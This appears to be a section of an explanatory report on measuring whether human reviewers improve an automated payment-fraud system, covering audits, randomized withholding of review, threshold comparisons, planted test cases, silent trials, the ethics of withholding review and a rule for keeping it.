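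An audit's accuracy depends on the auditors' evidence about which decisions were correct. Suppose ordinary reviewers audited the 1,000 payments in their usual four minutes each. They would find seven of the ten errors, but they would also wrongly mark about 50 of the 990 correct decisions as errors. The measured error rate would be 5.7%, nearly six times the true rate. Auditors need better evidence than reviewers have, such as a call to the customer or the eventual dispute record.

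Even at four minutes each, 1,000 audits would take 67 hours of staff time. But these payments have already gone through, so auditors can do the work in quiet periods without delaying anyone.

Audits also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how much it may have changed. Without that assumption, the same audit records are compatible with all of today's automatic decisions being right or all of them being wrong.

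Deng's method raises the estimated error rate to allow for the age of the evidence. Suppose an audit puts the error rate at no more than 1.8%, its results are eight weeks old on average, and the service assumes the rate could rise by 0.1 points a week. The cautious estimate is then 2.6%. If the service's limit were 2%, Deng's method would send those payments to human reviewers until better evidence arrived.

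That would be a mistake for the payment service, because its reviewers would introduce more errors than they corrected on such low-risk payments. A larger audit or a second automated check would be better.

Deng tested the method with simulated audits on three sets of financial data. On the assumption that error rates stayed constant, the method automated 67% to 84% of decisions. People still had to look at 24% to 46% of cases, either to decide them or to audit them. With too few audits, it took longer to gather enough evidence to justify automation, while too many added to the workload.

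### Randomly withholding review

If the service can establish the correct decision for every escalated payment, it doesn't need a trial to count the errors that review corrected or introduced. It can compare the saved proposal and the final decision with the correct one. A trial becomes useful when the service can establish the correct decision only for released payments, or when waiting changes the outcome, for example because a genuine customer cancels.

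In such a trial, a random draw either sends an escalated payment to a reviewer or lets the software's proposal take effect at once. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that makes this design especially useful. Suppose each group contains 2,000 payments and the service sees these results:

| | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Released payments that proved fraudulent | 200 | 80 |
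| Payments blocked | 700 | 665 |

Random assignment gives both groups about the same amount of fraud. Reviewers released 120 fewer fraudulent payments, so they must have blocked about 120 more. But they blocked 35 fewer payments in total, so they must also have blocked about 155 fewer genuine ones. Errors therefore fell by about 275, or 13.75% of the group, even though nobody found out whether any particular blocked payment was fraudulent.

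This reasoning assumes that an outcome depends only on the final decision, not on who made it, and that the treatment of one payment doesn't affect another. The second assumption can easily fail. If half of the escalated payments skip review, reviewers' utilisation falls from 80% to 40%. They then have more time for the remaining payments, so the trial may make review look better and faster than it would be at the normal workload.

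The number of cases needed in each group depends on the error rates without review, p₀, and with it, p₁:

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

| Comparison | Error rates | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated payments, with and without review | 25% and 11.25% | 120 |
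| The same, with much weaker reviewers | 25% and 22% | 3,100 |
| Payments close to the threshold | 12% and 8% | 880 |
| All payments, with and without a review system | 2% and 1.45% | 8,800 |

A test of all payments needs so many cases because 96% of them never go to a reviewer in either group. Those payments add random variation but no information about the reviewers. The service would receive enough payments for that test in about three hours, but would then have to establish the truth about 17,600 payments instead of 240.

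Even 120 payments per group are enough to show only that review reduces errors. If the error rate fell by the expected 13.75 percentage points, the 95% range would run from about 4 to 23 points. Review costs £4 a payment and an error costs £100, so review pays for itself only if the error rate falls by more than four points. Reliably showing that the fall exceeds four points would take about 240 payments in each group.

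To keep reviewers' workload close to normal, the service could skip review for only one escalated payment in ten. Detecting the same fall in errors would then take about 83 unreviewed payments and 750 reviewed ones. The service receives 240 escalated payments an hour, but it should spread the trial over several weeks because a single hour might be unusually quiet or contain one large fraud.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

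If a service reviews payments with an estimated risk above 12%, a payment at 12.1% goes to a reviewer and one at 11.9% does not, though the two are much alike. Comparing many such pairs can show what review adds, without changing how the service treats anyone.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) used this method on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. A tool there flags edits in colour when their estimated chance of being harmful passes certain thresholds. Volunteers undid under 6% of edits just below the "maybe damaging" threshold and about 17% just above it. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the share rose from about 25% to 47%. The edits on each side of a threshold were nearly alike, so the flag itself probably caused most of the difference.

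This shows that flags changed what volunteers did, but not that the volunteers were right. As a partial check, the researchers measured the share of removals that a third person reversed. For unregistered editors, that share fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.1% to 2.8%. There was no clear change for registered editors without a profile page. Flags therefore led to many more removals without making each one more likely to be reversed.

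The method fails if people can aim for one side of the threshold, as a fraudster might by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. It also fails if something else changes at the threshold. On some Wikipedias, software automatically undid edits above the highest threshold, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues were less confident in their results there.

The comparison also applies only to cases near the threshold, so it does not show how much review helps with riskier payments. Among the service's payments with a 12% risk, review reduces the error rate to 8%. That improvement is worth £4 a payment, which equals the cost of the review, as it should if the threshold is in the right place. If review reduced the error rate by more than this, the service should escalate more payments, and if it reduced the rate by less, the service should escalate fewer.

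### Planted test cases

The service can also plant payments with known answers in the review queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Because the service can score these reviews immediately, they can reveal a falling catch rate months before customers' disputes do. With 100 planted errors and a true catch rate of 70%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

Planted cases have to resemble the real mix. If the service planted 20 wrong proposals an hour and no correct ones, the share of wrong proposals would rise from 25% to 31%, and reviewers might become more alert. In an earlier study of the same retailer's analysts, which used an artificial mix where half the payments were fraudulent, the software's risk score made the analysts much less accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the true share of 15% and found the opposite. They also changed other parts of the design,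 but they think the unrealistic mix may have contributed to the difference.

A more basic limitation is that planners can plant only the kinds of fraud they already know about, so reviewers might catch every planted case and still miss a new scam.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in reviewers' training and ensuring that overriding the software doesn't harm their careers when managers set targets for speed. Reviewers need the same protection during a test. If they could lose their jobs for missing one planted fraud, they would have a strong reason to block anything doubtful, which would raise both the catch rate and the wrongful-overturn rate. Managers should tell staff that some cases are planted, but not which ones, and should plant correct proposals as well as wrong ones.

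### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a new model or threshold runs in the background, and the service records the decisions it would have led to. This puts nobody's payment at risk, but the trial can't show the outcomes of decisions that never took effect.

Suppose a new model would have released 40 payments in an hour that the current service blocked. On those payments, it would have made 40 fewer errors than the service if all were genuine, and 40 more if all were fraudulent. This uncertainty alone is larger than the 33 errors an hour that reviewers prevent. The service could narrow it by contacting those customers or by releasing a few of the payments at random.

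The service could also test reviewers by having them judge payments separately while the software's decisions take effect. This would measure how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes and how often they wrongly overturn its correct decisions, without delaying customers. But reviewers might take less care if they knew their answers changed nothing, and the test wouldn't measure how customers respond to waiting.

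D'Amour points out that a company can run software on old cases as often as it likes, but once a person has seen the software's advice, the company can't find out how they would have decided without it. To learn how people decide without the advice, the company has to withhold it from a random group, or at least record each person's opinion before showing it.

### The ethics of withholding review

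If review works as well as the payment service assumes, withholding it from 120 escalated payments would cause about 16 extra wrong decisions. Some would harm people outside the trial, such as the owner of a stolen card.

The best argument for a trial of human review is that nobody yet knows whether review helps. A service that never tests its reviewers also puts its customers at risk, but learns nothing from it. The case for a trial weakens as evidence accumulates, so the service should decide in advance when to end it.

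Withholding review is easier to justify for payments near the threshold, where the expected benefit of review is small, or during a backlog, when some payments will miss review anyway. During a backlog, a lottery among payments of similar risk is a fair way to divide reviewers' limited time, and it produces evidence about surges. The service should not withhold review from very large payments, decisions it can't undo or decisions for which the law requires human involvement. It should cover any losses that result from withholding review. Manapat imagines a risk team setting a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud that the company deliberately lets through.

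If these safeguards aren't enough, the service can instead compare payments on either side of the threshold. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that this design can support causal conclusions without experiments on people who haven't consented.

### A rule for keeping human review

Before collecting results, the service should write down the cost of an error, the cost of a minute, the deadline and the number of cases it will examine. It should then keep human review for a given band of risk only if it meets these conditions, both on ordinary days and in surges:

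1. Review leaves fewer wrong decisions, counting the errors that reviewers introduce, and chance is an unlikely explanation.
2. The errors prevented are worth more than the staff time and the delay.
3. No more than the permitted share of cases misses the deadline.

On an ordinary day, the payment service as a whole meets all three. It prevents 33 errors an hour, has a net value of £2,190 and keeps nearly all payments within six minutes.

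By contrast, review would barely cover its cost in the earlier surge, when escalations doubled for an hour and the average wait rose to 18 minutes. If reviewers were as accurate as usual, each review would prevent errors worth £13.75 and cost £13, including the delay. If the catch rate slipped from 70% to 65%, the benefit would fall to £12.50 and review would lose money. Of the 1,200 payments escalated during the surge and the recovery, about 1,000 would also miss the six-minute deadline.

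Monthly figures would hide this failure. A service that runs around the clock escalates about 173,000 payments a month, so 1,000 late payments are only 0.6% of the total, within the 1% limit. The service should report surges separately. It also needs results from several surges, because payments in the same surge tend to share a cause and one surge may be unlike the next.

If a review rule fails the test during a surge, the service needs a different rule for surges, and the new rule has to pass the same test. The failure is not a reason to abandon review on ordinary days.
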